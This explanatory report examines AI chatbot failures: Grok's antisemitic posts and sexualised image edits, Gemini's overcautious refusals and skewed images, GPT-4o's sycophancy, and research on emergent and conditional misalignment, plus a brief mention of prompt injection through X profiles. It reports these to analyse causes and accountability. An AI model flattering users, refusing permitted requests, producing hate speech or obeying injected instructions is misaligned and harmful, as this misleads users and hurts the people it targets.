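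The timeline below combines xAI's statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, with news reports, including CBS News's coverage and Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025). Times are Pacific.

| Date in July 2025 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" | CBS News |
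| 5 July | Grok posts that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios | Axios |
| 6 or 7 July | xAI adds a line about "politically incorrect" claims to the published prompt | Czopek; Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | An update brings old instructions back into use, by xAI's account | Engadget |
| 8 July | Grok praises Hitler; xAI deletes posts and pauses the account's replies | Engadget; CBS News |
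| 9 July | Musk says Grok was "too compliant" and releases Grok 4 | Czopek |
| 11–12 July, overnight | xAI apologises, identifies the instructions it blames and says it is publishing the new prompt on GitHub | Engadget |

In the line added to the published prompt, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The exact day is uncertain. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that xAI changed the prompt on Monday 7 July. But according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised by The Decoder, the instruction was in place by 6 July.

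The worst posts began after a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg called children who died in floods at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok misidentified a woman in a screenshot as Steinberg and commented on the surname with a catchphrase that antisemites use about Jews. When users asked what the phrase meant, Grok replied that people with such surnames keep turning up in "anti-white" activism. One user then asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, and Grok named Hitler. In other replies, it described the Nazi camps with approval, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave violent descriptions of sexual assault. CBS News reports that Grok wrote several times that it had misidentified the woman, then resumed making antisemitic comments about her, sometimes in the same conversation.

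xAI says that it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and that the update was live for 16 hours. Sixteen hours from 11 p.m. is 3 p.m. the next day, so even if xAI noticed only at noon, Grok kept replying for another three hours. By then it was 6 p.m. in New York, about when Grok began to disown its earlier posts. An hour later, a statement on the account said that xAI was removing posts and had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which sounds like an output filter.

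### xAI's explanation

According to xAI, the update had unexpectedly brought back instructions that the company had stopped using. Its engineers ran tests that removed parts of the system to see what changed, and traced the behaviour to three lines. The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. The Blaze reported that the old text also told Grok to be "maximally based", internet slang for saying what one thinks without caring who objects. xAI said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model".

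xAI said the three lines steered Grok to "ignore its core values" in order to be engaging, and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. If that is right, xAI's rules contradicted each other, and Grok broke some of them in its posts by following these three lines.

xAI's account also shows how little the measures it had promised in May achieved. Publishing the prompts didn't help, because the line about offending people had never appeared in the published history, as Willison found. Review, if anyone reviewed the update, missed the old instructions. The team watching around the clock did not stop the replies until the update had been live for 16 hours. That delay mattered, because members of Congress later counted more than 100 uses of one antisemitic trope in a single hour.

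### Was Grok too compliant?

Musk gave a shorter explanation on 9 July, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate, CBS News reported. This is compatible with xAI's explanation, since a chatbot instructed to match the tone of a thread will be easy to provoke. It also fits the question about 20th-century figures, which was clearly meant to provoke it.

It explains less about how the exchange began, because Grok brought up the surname before users asked about it. Engadget also reports that some of Grok's Nazi references were unprompted. Grok might still have picked up the catchphrase from other posts in the thread, but xAI deleted many of its replies, so outsiders mostly have screenshots that users chose for their shock value. Those screenshots are enough to prove that Grok wrote the posts, but not to determine what share of its hateful replies followed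 a provocation.

Microsoft had faced the same problem nine years earlier. In March 2016 it released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter (now X) that was meant to talk like a young American and learn from its conversations. Users soon got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, in some cases by telling it to repeat their words, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. The company apologised and blamed a coordinated attack on a weakness it had overlooked. Tay was a much simpler program than Grok, and its users had found the weakness themselves, whereas Grok, according to xAI, had written instructions to reflect the tone of the people it was replying to. After Tay, any developer should have expected some of those people to be hateful.

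### The prompt, the training or both

Outside researchers disagreed with xAI about the model. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation that owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that xAI had trained Grok partly on X posts, which can be full of conspiracy theories. But he also stressed that chatbots are so sensitive to instructions that a single sentence can fundamentally change their replies. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought the posts probably came from a quiet early launch of Grok 4. According to Newsday, she told reporters that a proper repair would probably require retraining, and that filters and prompt edits were "Band-Aids".

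The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it "very credulous" to blame a prompt update. He argued that a small prompt change can't push other companies' models into Nazism. On his argument, even if the instructions did trigger Grok's posts, they could do so only because xAI had trained Grok less carefully than its rivals train their models.

xAI's experiments can't answer Bicking. Suppose its engineers gave Grok 1,000 posts from X and got 50 hateful replies with the three lines and one without them. That would show that the lines were a cause. But if another company's model, given the same posts and the same three lines, produced only two hateful replies, the difference between the models would be a cause as well. By changing only the instructions, xAI could show that they mattered, but not that the model was blameless. Bicking's claim needs the same test, and outsiders could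 run at least half of it by giving the three lines to other models.

The post about Hollywood on 5 July is the strongest evidence that something besides the update was wrong. Grok wrote it two days before the old instructions came back, and probably before xAI added the "politically incorrect" line to the published prompt. The post was much milder than the praise of Hitler, but it repeated an old antisemitic trope. According to Axios, Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council pointed out that Grok had used the catchphrase about surnames before, although he blamed the prompts from "a few days ago" for turning Grok into "an antisemitism machine". The earlier posts could have come from training, from other posts that Grok found on X, or from whatever Musk meant on 4 July by an improvement. Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its behaviour on another, so even a harmless-looking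 improvement could have been responsible.

The published line about politically incorrect claims may still have contributed to the posts, although xAI did not include it among the three it blamed. Willison understood that xAI had removed it from Grok 3's prompt, apparently in response to the posts. That could have been a precaution, since the engineers may not yet have known on 8 July which words had caused the problem. The line also required good evidence, and there is none for anything Grok wrote about Jewish surnames, but a model may not apply such a condition as carefully as its author expects.

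Tests by the *New York Times*, summarised by The Decoder, show that prompts can change Grok's political answers. After Grok was told to be politically incorrect, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, which suggests that prompts can only partly shift a trained model's politics. But a more conservative answer about taxes is different from hate speech, and the tests don't show that the published instruction caused Grok to praise Hitler.

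Grok's recovery does not reveal the cause either. Within four days, xAI had paused the account, added what seems to have been a filter, removed the old instructions, rebuilt the surrounding software and released a new model. Any of these changes could have stopped the posts. Grok's own explanations don't settle the question, because a chatbot cannot reliably explain why it wrote something. Grok called its praise of Hitler an error "from an earlier model iteration", which contradicts xAI's later claim that the model was not at fault. Readers could easily confuse Grok's explanations with xAI's official statements, because both were posted from the same account.

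Outsiders would need the July version of the model, the complete prompt history and the deleted threads to settle the matter. But xAI is responsible for the failure either way, because it trained the model, wrote both sets of instructions, approved or failed to stop the update, and decided which filters to run.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

Users noticed a different problem with Grok 4 within two days of its release. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Before replying "Israel", it searched the web for Musk's stance and X for his posts on the subject. Its visible reasoning included the remark that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence".

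Willison admitted that the question was a "gotcha", and the result was not consistent. For another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a long reply despite the one-word limit, with a table of each side's arguments.

Willison found no instruction to follow Musk in the system prompt, which Grok repeated freely when asked. He guessed that the model had inferred, from the facts that xAI built it and Musk owns xAI, that Musk's views were relevant when someone asked for its own. On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation, saying that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked up what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company.

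Even if nobody at xAI intended this, a chatbot that consults its owner's views before answering a contested question does not follow a neutral procedure. This gives people who agree with Musk an advantage, and a user who sees only the word "Israel" cannot tell where the answer came from.

xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. This addresses the searches, but not any slant from training. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI also intended to correct the habit in the model itself. It points out that xAI had published its prompts but very little about Grok's training data or methods, which makes such a correction hard for outsiders to check.

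The same update of 15 July dealt with an after-effect of the antisemitic posts, which an earlier model had written. When a user asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and gave that name as its answer.

The revised prompt kept the instruction on politically incorrect claims but now required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", where the earlier version had only required such claims to be well substantiated. xAI also instructed Grok to avoid engaging directly with users who seemed to be provoking or manipulating it, a sensible response to the baiting on 8 July. xAI evidently did not see the aim of being politically incorrect as itself the problem.

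### Governments respond

Turkey acted first, but over different posts. On 9 July, after prosecutors cited a threat to public order, a court ordered a ban on Grok because it had published vulgar remarks about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The Oversight Board counts Turkey among the countries that punish criticism of the authorities, so the ban is better evidence of what Turkish law forbids than of serious harm from the remarks. On the same day, Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said he would report Grok to the European Commission so that it could investigate and, if necessary, fine X. Grok had also insulted Polish politicians, but Gawkowski spoke of hate speech "controlled by algorithms".

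On 21 July, 16 members of Congress from both parties wrote to Musk. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), they asked whether xAI tests updates for antisemitism, whether tests before the May and July changes had shown warning signs, and, if so, why xAI had released the updates. They also asked what had happened to the checks promised in May. These are the right questions, because a company that saw the problem and went ahead is more to blame than one whose tests missed it. But the letter only requested answers by 11 August and set no penalty for ignoring it.

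The lawmakers were less careful about the Holocaust reply in May. They wrote that xAI had blamed it on an unauthorised modification, citing the company's statement about the 14 May prompt change. But the quoted parts of that statement describe an instruction about one political topic, and The Decoder had reported that xAI left it unclear whether the change was connected to the Holocaust reply.

### More offensive posts in 2026

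Grok produced offensive posts again in March 2026, when X users began asking it for "vulgar" comments. It posted racist abuse and profanities about Islam and Hinduism, as Harris (2026) reported in *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*. It also falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, a football stadium crush that killed 97 people. The British government, which had threatened to ban X two months earlier over sexualised images from Grok, called the posts "sickening and irresponsible".

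X's head of global government affairs, Wifredo Fernández, told a parliamentary committee that there had been "some unacceptable responses". According to Sky News' *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (2026), he said X had acted on the posts and engineers were working to ensure it didn't happen again.

Unlike in July, no change of instructions is known to have preceded these posts. Users asked for abuse and Grok supplied it. This is closer to the problem Musk had called being "too compliant", which he had said xAI was addressing. The users' requests don't excuse the posts, because the replies were public and the people insulted had not asked for anything.

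In August 2026, users again got Grok to post offensive false claims, through a loophole involving the descriptions on their X profiles, IBTimes UK reported. This appears to have been prompt injection, in which a chatbot follows instructions contained in text it should treat only as information. Reviewing and publishing the system prompt, as xAI promised in May 2025, offers little protection against such attacks because the harmful instruction comes from a user.

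## Gemini's images and GPT-4o's flattery: failures of tuning

xAI blamed Grok's posts on instructions that included not being afraid to offend people, an aim many would have questioned from the start. Google and OpenAI got into trouble with aims that few people would reject. Google wanted its image generator to show people of more than one ethnicity, and OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to give answers that users liked. Both companies adjusted their products towards the aim, which engineers loosely call tuning, and both went too far.

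### Gemini's pictures of people

At the start of February 2024, Google added an image generator built on Imagen 2 to the Gemini app. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and complaining that it apparently refused to show white people, as Gizmodo (2024) reported. Google stopped it from generating pictures of people on 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

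The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan said Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any group.

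The original aim is easy to defend. A request for "football players" leaves their ethnicity open, and an image model tends to repeat whatever is most common in its training pictures. If 80 in 100 training pictures of vets showed white people, a model that always drew the most typical vet would draw a white one every time. To correct this, someone has to choose the mix of people shown, which could match the profession, the user's country or the world. Raghavan didn't say which Google had in mind.

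The correction makes sense only when the request leaves the person's race open. "A German soldier in 1943" largely settles it, and so does "a white veterinarian with a dog", one of Raghavan's examples of a request that Gemini should simply fulfil. If Gemini drew a Black teacher on request but refused to draw the white veterinarian, it would fail procedural neutrality, whatever Google intended.

Raghavan did not describe the tests Google ran before the launch. If they used only open requests, such as one for someone walking a dog, Gemini could have scored perfectly by varying the people in every picture, and the same behavior would have produced the Vikings. A few historical requests would probably have exposed the problem.

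### The rewriting that Google did not confirm

Many people believed that Gemini added words about ethnicity or sex to users' requests before passing them to the image model. Users posted screenshots in which Gemini, when asked, described doing this. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, told the *Washington Post* that Google might have been doing it, so that "portrait of a chef" could become a request for a portrait of an indigenous chef. OpenAI had already described rewriting requests for its image generator, DALL-E 3.

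Hidden rewriting would explain the pictures well, since a program that adds an ethnicity to every request for a person will add one to a request for a Viking. But fine-tuning the image model on deliberately varied pictures could have had the same result. Mitchell was offering a hypothesis, and a chatbot's account of its own workings is poor evidence, as Grok's conflicting explanations showed. Raghavan wrote only of "tuning", which could cover either method. He also said the Gemini app is separate from Google's underlying models, which is consistent with a fault in something added for the app but doesn't identify what was added. Google could have settled the question by publishing the text that the image model received for a few of the requests that produced the criticized pictures.

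The pause lasted six months. On 28 August 2024, Google announced that pictures of people would return over the following days with a newer model, Imagen 3, starting with paying subscribers who used Gemini in English. Google still ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, depictions of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Those limits address different risks from the one that caused the pause. Raghavan had promised "extensive testing" before the return, but outsiders had to judge the repair mainly by trying the product.

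### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version praised users and agreed with them far too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for encouragement, which it gave. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the flattery was a content-policy failure where it did harm.

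Flattery need not favour either political side. A chatbot could tell a supporter of a higher minimum wage that her view is wise, and tell an opponent that his is wise too. Because it treated them alike, it might pass a test based on matching requests, but both users would come away more certain and no better informed. This is close to the "reflective neutrality" that Fisher and colleagues describe, except that OpenAI did not choose it.

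OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, published three days later, explained that OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers with several reward signals, including signals for correctness, safety, adherence to the Model Spec and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

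A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs-up signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. With a fifth of the total weight on the thumbs-up signal, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With two-fifths, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Preference training can turn even a narrow lead like this into a strong tendency. Two changes that each moved a fifth of the weight away from the main signal would therefore look harmless if engineers tested them separately, but together they would make the model flatter users. OpenAI tests many adjustments independently before combining them, and it says each of these had looked beneficial by itself.

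### Do people reward flattery?

OpenAI's account assumes that users tend to approve of agreeable answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Meta researchers Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this in three public collections of human ratings. People preferred the more agreeable of two answers more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points among paid crowdworkers, 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between models, and only 1.5 points in a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values. Much of this preference was harmless because the user was right.

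The exception matters for GPT-4o because Chatbot Arena's voters are probably the closest of the three groups to people rating ChatGPT's answers with a thumbs up or down. When Chatbot Arena users made moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong, the margin in favour of agreement rose to 23.4 points, compared with −2.3 in the five-country collection. This supports OpenAI's explanation. It also suggests that the problem comes from certain kinds of feedback on certain kinds of question, and that a developer could correct for it without giving up on users' ratings.

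Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the exponential weighting described earlier to this preference for agreement. Let *p* be the share of a model's answers that agree with a user's false belief before preference training. In the idealised case, training changes that share by

*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*1 − *m*0)/*Z*,

where *m*1 is the average weight that training gives to agreeing answers, *m*0 is the average for the others, and *Z* is the average over all answers. A few very highly rated flattering answers can raise *m*1 a great deal.

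The factor *p*(1 − *p*) means that training does the most damage where the model's answers were already mixed. If agreeing answers get one and a half times the weight of the others, a model that agreed half the time will agree 60 percent of the time, while one that agreed 2 percent of the time will agree about 3 percent of the time. A chatbot may therefore keep saying that Paris is the capital of France while becoming much more likely to tell someone that a risky business plan is brilliant.

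### Why the update passed its tests

OpenAI's standard tests before the launch "generally looked good". They covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, among other things. But no test that could hold up a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could hold one up mostly concerned malicious users rather than ordinary people, such as someone asking for an opinion of her poem.

The company also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This was weaker evidence than it appeared, because such trials measure thumbs-up rates, preferences between two answers and patterns of use, which are much the same things OpenAI had just trained the model to produce. A larger trial would have made the company more confident but would have had the same flaw. A short trial also misses effects that build up over time, and OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered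 how people's interactions with ChatGPT change.

The best warning came from expert testers, whose job was to talk to the model and judge how it behaved. Some said it "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, a risk in GPT-4o that OpenAI had been discussing for some time, and several were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update despite favourable measurements. It released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

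That admission makes OpenAI more to blame than if its tests had only been too narrow, because it also set aside a warning from its testers, the people best placed to give one. OpenAI mentioned the testers only in its second explanation. Willison (2025) had called the first "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good engineering report on a service failure.

The second report is much more informative than anything Google published about Gemini, but it is still OpenAI's own account. The company calls its diagnosis an "early assessment". It did not publish an experiment in which it retrained the model without the thumbs-up signal, and outsiders can't run one.

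### The rollback and the new launch rules

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Some users had the faulty model for about five days, though the prompt edit partly fixed it after three. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

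OpenAI promised several changes to how it launches models:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, can now block a launch, even if the evidence is only testers' judgement and the user trials look good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the launch process, and OpenAI will improve its other tests, including those of whether a model follows the Model Spec.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give detailed feedback.
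- The company will announce even small updates and describe their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle.

The first change matters most because it addresses the decision that went wrong. More tests would help with sycophancy but might miss the next unexpected fault, whereas a tester can notice that something is off without being able to identify it. OpenAI still decides when an impression is serious enough to act on, and it will face commercial pressure to launch each time.

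Another promised remedy could make flattery worse. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it would offer more personalisation and let users choose among several default personalities. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Choosing a blunt personality may protect a user who wants candour, but giving a chatbot more information about its users can also help it tell them what they would like to hear.

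### Warmth and accuracy

Neither company intended the behaviour that embarrassed it. Tuning changes numbers that a model uses for every request, so improving its answers to one kind of request can alter its answers to others. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), is the closest experimental parallel to the GPT-4o case. They had the replies in real chatbot conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, then fine-tuned five models on them, including an earlier version of GPT-4o. The training was not meant to make the models less truthful.

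The warm models nevertheless made more mistakes, by 7.4 percentage points on average across questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. When the user stated a false belief, the gap rose to 11 points. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the original models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the warm models' extra errors. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem, much as OpenAI did.

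Developers can't always find the problem by reading the training data either. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, a model whose training is public. After the model answered a factual question correctly, they had the user object. It gave up its correct answer 12 percent of the time before preference training and 32 percent afterwards, even though the preference data contained no examples of a model giving way like this.

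The cause seems to have been the models that wrote the examples. In half of the data, a large Qwen model wrote all the preferred answers and a small one wrote all the rejected answers, and the large one was 22.5 times as likely to give way to a user. Training on this half alone produced a rate of 35 percent. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6 percent. Both runs used the same prompts and answers, so the difference must have come from which model's answers the training rewarded. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect, because the influence was spread thinly over the whole collection.

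### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one task can change how it behaves on unrelated subjects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that, when asked about other subjects, the model sometimes recommended violence as a way to make quick money, told users to electrocute themselves or argued for eradicating humanity. Betley's team called this "emergent misalignment". Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developer wants, and it was emergent because nothing in the training examples mentioned such subjects.

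*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time to eight questions that the researchers had picked because the replies were interesting, but only 6 percent of the time to 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6 percent figure is the fairer estimate, and it is still remarkable for a model that had only been taught to write bad code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. So insecure code alone did not produce the effect, and it seemed to matter that the assistant was harming an unsuspecting user.

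Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same result without training on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in one field at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtle errors in the training data caused slightly more misalignment than ridiculous ones.

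To find a cause, Wang and colleagues broke the model's internal activity down into about 2.1 million patterns. One of these, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. One reading is that a model learns in pretraining to write as many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Making such a character more prominent may be an easy way to fit thousands of examples of harmful advice, and the character would then affect the model's answers on other subjects too. Domingues and colleagues report that the explanation is still contested.

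The effect is also less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model). Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models with 13 sets of training examples and found no clear link between the effect and model size. On their scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible), the models' averages ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. The highest-scoring model had also lost some of its general ability, which may account for part of the result. When the UK's AI Security Institute taught open models to cheat on coding tasks, wider misbehaviour followed only inconsistently (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*).

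Domingues and colleagues found that training models on sycophantic answers also worsened their other behaviour, by 0.33 on average. This was more than twice the effect of training them on bad financial advice.

This mechanism is possible, but nobody has shown that it caused any of the failures described here, or that Google, OpenAI or xAI trained on deliberately bad examples like those used in the experiments. A rule without exceptions would be enough to produce Gemini's pictures. GPT-4o's flattery was close to what the new reward signal favoured. Grok's praise of Hitler looks more like the laboratory results, which included praise of Nazis, but its cause remains unsettled.

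The experiments offer some guidance on repairs. Wang and colleagues removed the misbehaviour caused by training on insecure code by training the model on about 200 harmless examples. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the misbehaviour appeared late in training, so stopping early avoided it while keeping 93 percent of the intended skill on average.

Such a repair may only hide the problem, however. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on one-fifth insecure code and four-fifths harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but the rate was 22.3 percent when it was told to format its answers like code. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples could show the same pattern. To check whether a repair has worked, developers should therefore also test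 the model with prompts that resemble the examples that caused the problem.

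## Legal responsibility: Grok's sexualised images and the suits against OpenAI

Google and OpenAI responded to the problems with Gemini's pictures and GPT-4o's flattery mainly with explanatory blog posts. xAI has had to answer to regulators and courts for Grok's image editor, which turned an enormous number of ordinary photographs into sexualised ones in the winter of 2025–26. Several American states and a number of families have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's conversations with users. Most of these cases are undecided, so the plaintiffs' claims remain allegations.

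### The scale of the image case

In December 2025, xAI opened Grok's image generation and editing tools to all users, according to the Virginia lawsuit that Rankin (2026) describes in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Grok published the results as replies on X. By the end of the month, many users were using it to sexualise photographs of women, and sometimes children, without their consent.

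The most widely quoted estimate, from the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), is "approximately three million sexualized images, including 23,000 that appear to depict children", as quoted in a news report on LexisNexis. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from more than 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly over 11 days and classified them with the help of AI, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). A table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 percent, were sexualised.

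The figure for children rests on about 100 pictures, or 0.5 percent of the sample. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000, and errors in judging age from pictures could widen that range. Later accounts have dropped these qualifications. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, by the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026), refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But CCDH's figure was an estimate, not a minimum, and its category of sexualised images, which included people in swimwear, is wider than the legal category of abuse material. The total of three million is also not a count of victims, because CCDH did not assess whether people had consented to the edits, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes.

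Other analyses support the overall scale more firmly than the number of children. The New York Times (2026) estimated conservatively that 1.8 million posts, or 41 percent, contained sexualised imagery of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 images, mostly from the last week of December, and found that 53 percent included people in minimal clothing. Google's Gemini classified 2 percent as showing someone aged 18 or younger, but only about 30 images showed young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000 such images, though the category is narrower than CCDH's and the dates differ. The total hardly matters in criminal law, because a single sexually explicit image of a real child can be illegal.

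### xAI's restrictions, and whether they worked

The first response came from Grok's own account, which posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them," as Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. As with Grok's posts in July 2025, these may not have been xAI's own words. An X spokesperson quoted by TechSpot put the emphasis on users, saying that anyone who had Grok make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content".

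xAI then restricted the tools in steps.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | Gap that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying subscribers could get images from Grok's replies on X | X's separate editing feature and Grok's own app and website stayed open to everyone |
| 14 January | X users could no longer have Grok edit real people into revealing clothes; xAI also blocked the feature in places where it was illegal | The standalone app reportedly still made such edits |
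| By 19 March | Only paying subscribers could use the image tool in the app and on the website | Paying subscribers kept access |

Charging for a tool may deter some abuse, because paying users are easier to identify. But it does not stop subscribers from abusing the tool, and Virginia says in its lawsuit that charging "simply made that generation profitable".

The limits of 14 January were the first aimed at the images themselves, but Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted a week later that the standalone app reportedly still undressed real people. Reuters reporters tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another, telling it that the person shown had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and with 29 of 43 at the end of the month. With so few requests, the drop from 82 to 67 percent is too small to show a real improvement.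 In June, Wired found that Grok was still hosting sexualised fakes of famous women.

Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January. They relied on assurances from X or xAI about new safeguards when they restored access between 21 January and 1 February. Reuters ran its second round of tests in the same period.

xAI has since become a subsidiary of SpaceX under the name SpaceX Super Intelligence. In a statement in November 2026, it called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said it had tightened protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It had already sued a user in July over alleged child abuse images, as Maruf reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*. People who request such images can certainly be guilty of a crime. But "bad actors" is a poor description of a use that accounted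 for between two-fifths and two-thirds of the images Grok was posting.

Virginia also blames the company's instructions. It says the company used the published system prompt to tell Grok to "assume good intent" and stated there that words such as "teenage" do not necessarily mean someone is underage. If so, the rules wrongly allowed some of the harm, and blaming users for breaking the rules would not answer that part of the case.

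### Regulators in Europe and Canada

On 26 January the EU opened a formal inquiry into X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the inquiry covers X's duty to assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok, including the spread of illegal content. It also covers X's duty to send the Commission a special risk report before deploying functions that would critically affect those risks.

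Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them mentioned Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that each of the three versions of Grok is either part of X or a "related system" that X must assess, although X could argue that Grok is a separate service from another company. Vergnolle's argument is persuasive for the version that replies inside X. The annual reports can't show whether X filed the special report, and only the Commission can decide whether X broke the law.

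The Commission had reached no decision by early December 2026, and it may take years. In a case against Meta over scam advertisements, it opened proceedings in April 2024 and published preliminary findings on 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). At the same pace, preliminary findings on Grok would come in August 2028. X could then reply, and in a final decision the Commission could fine it up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

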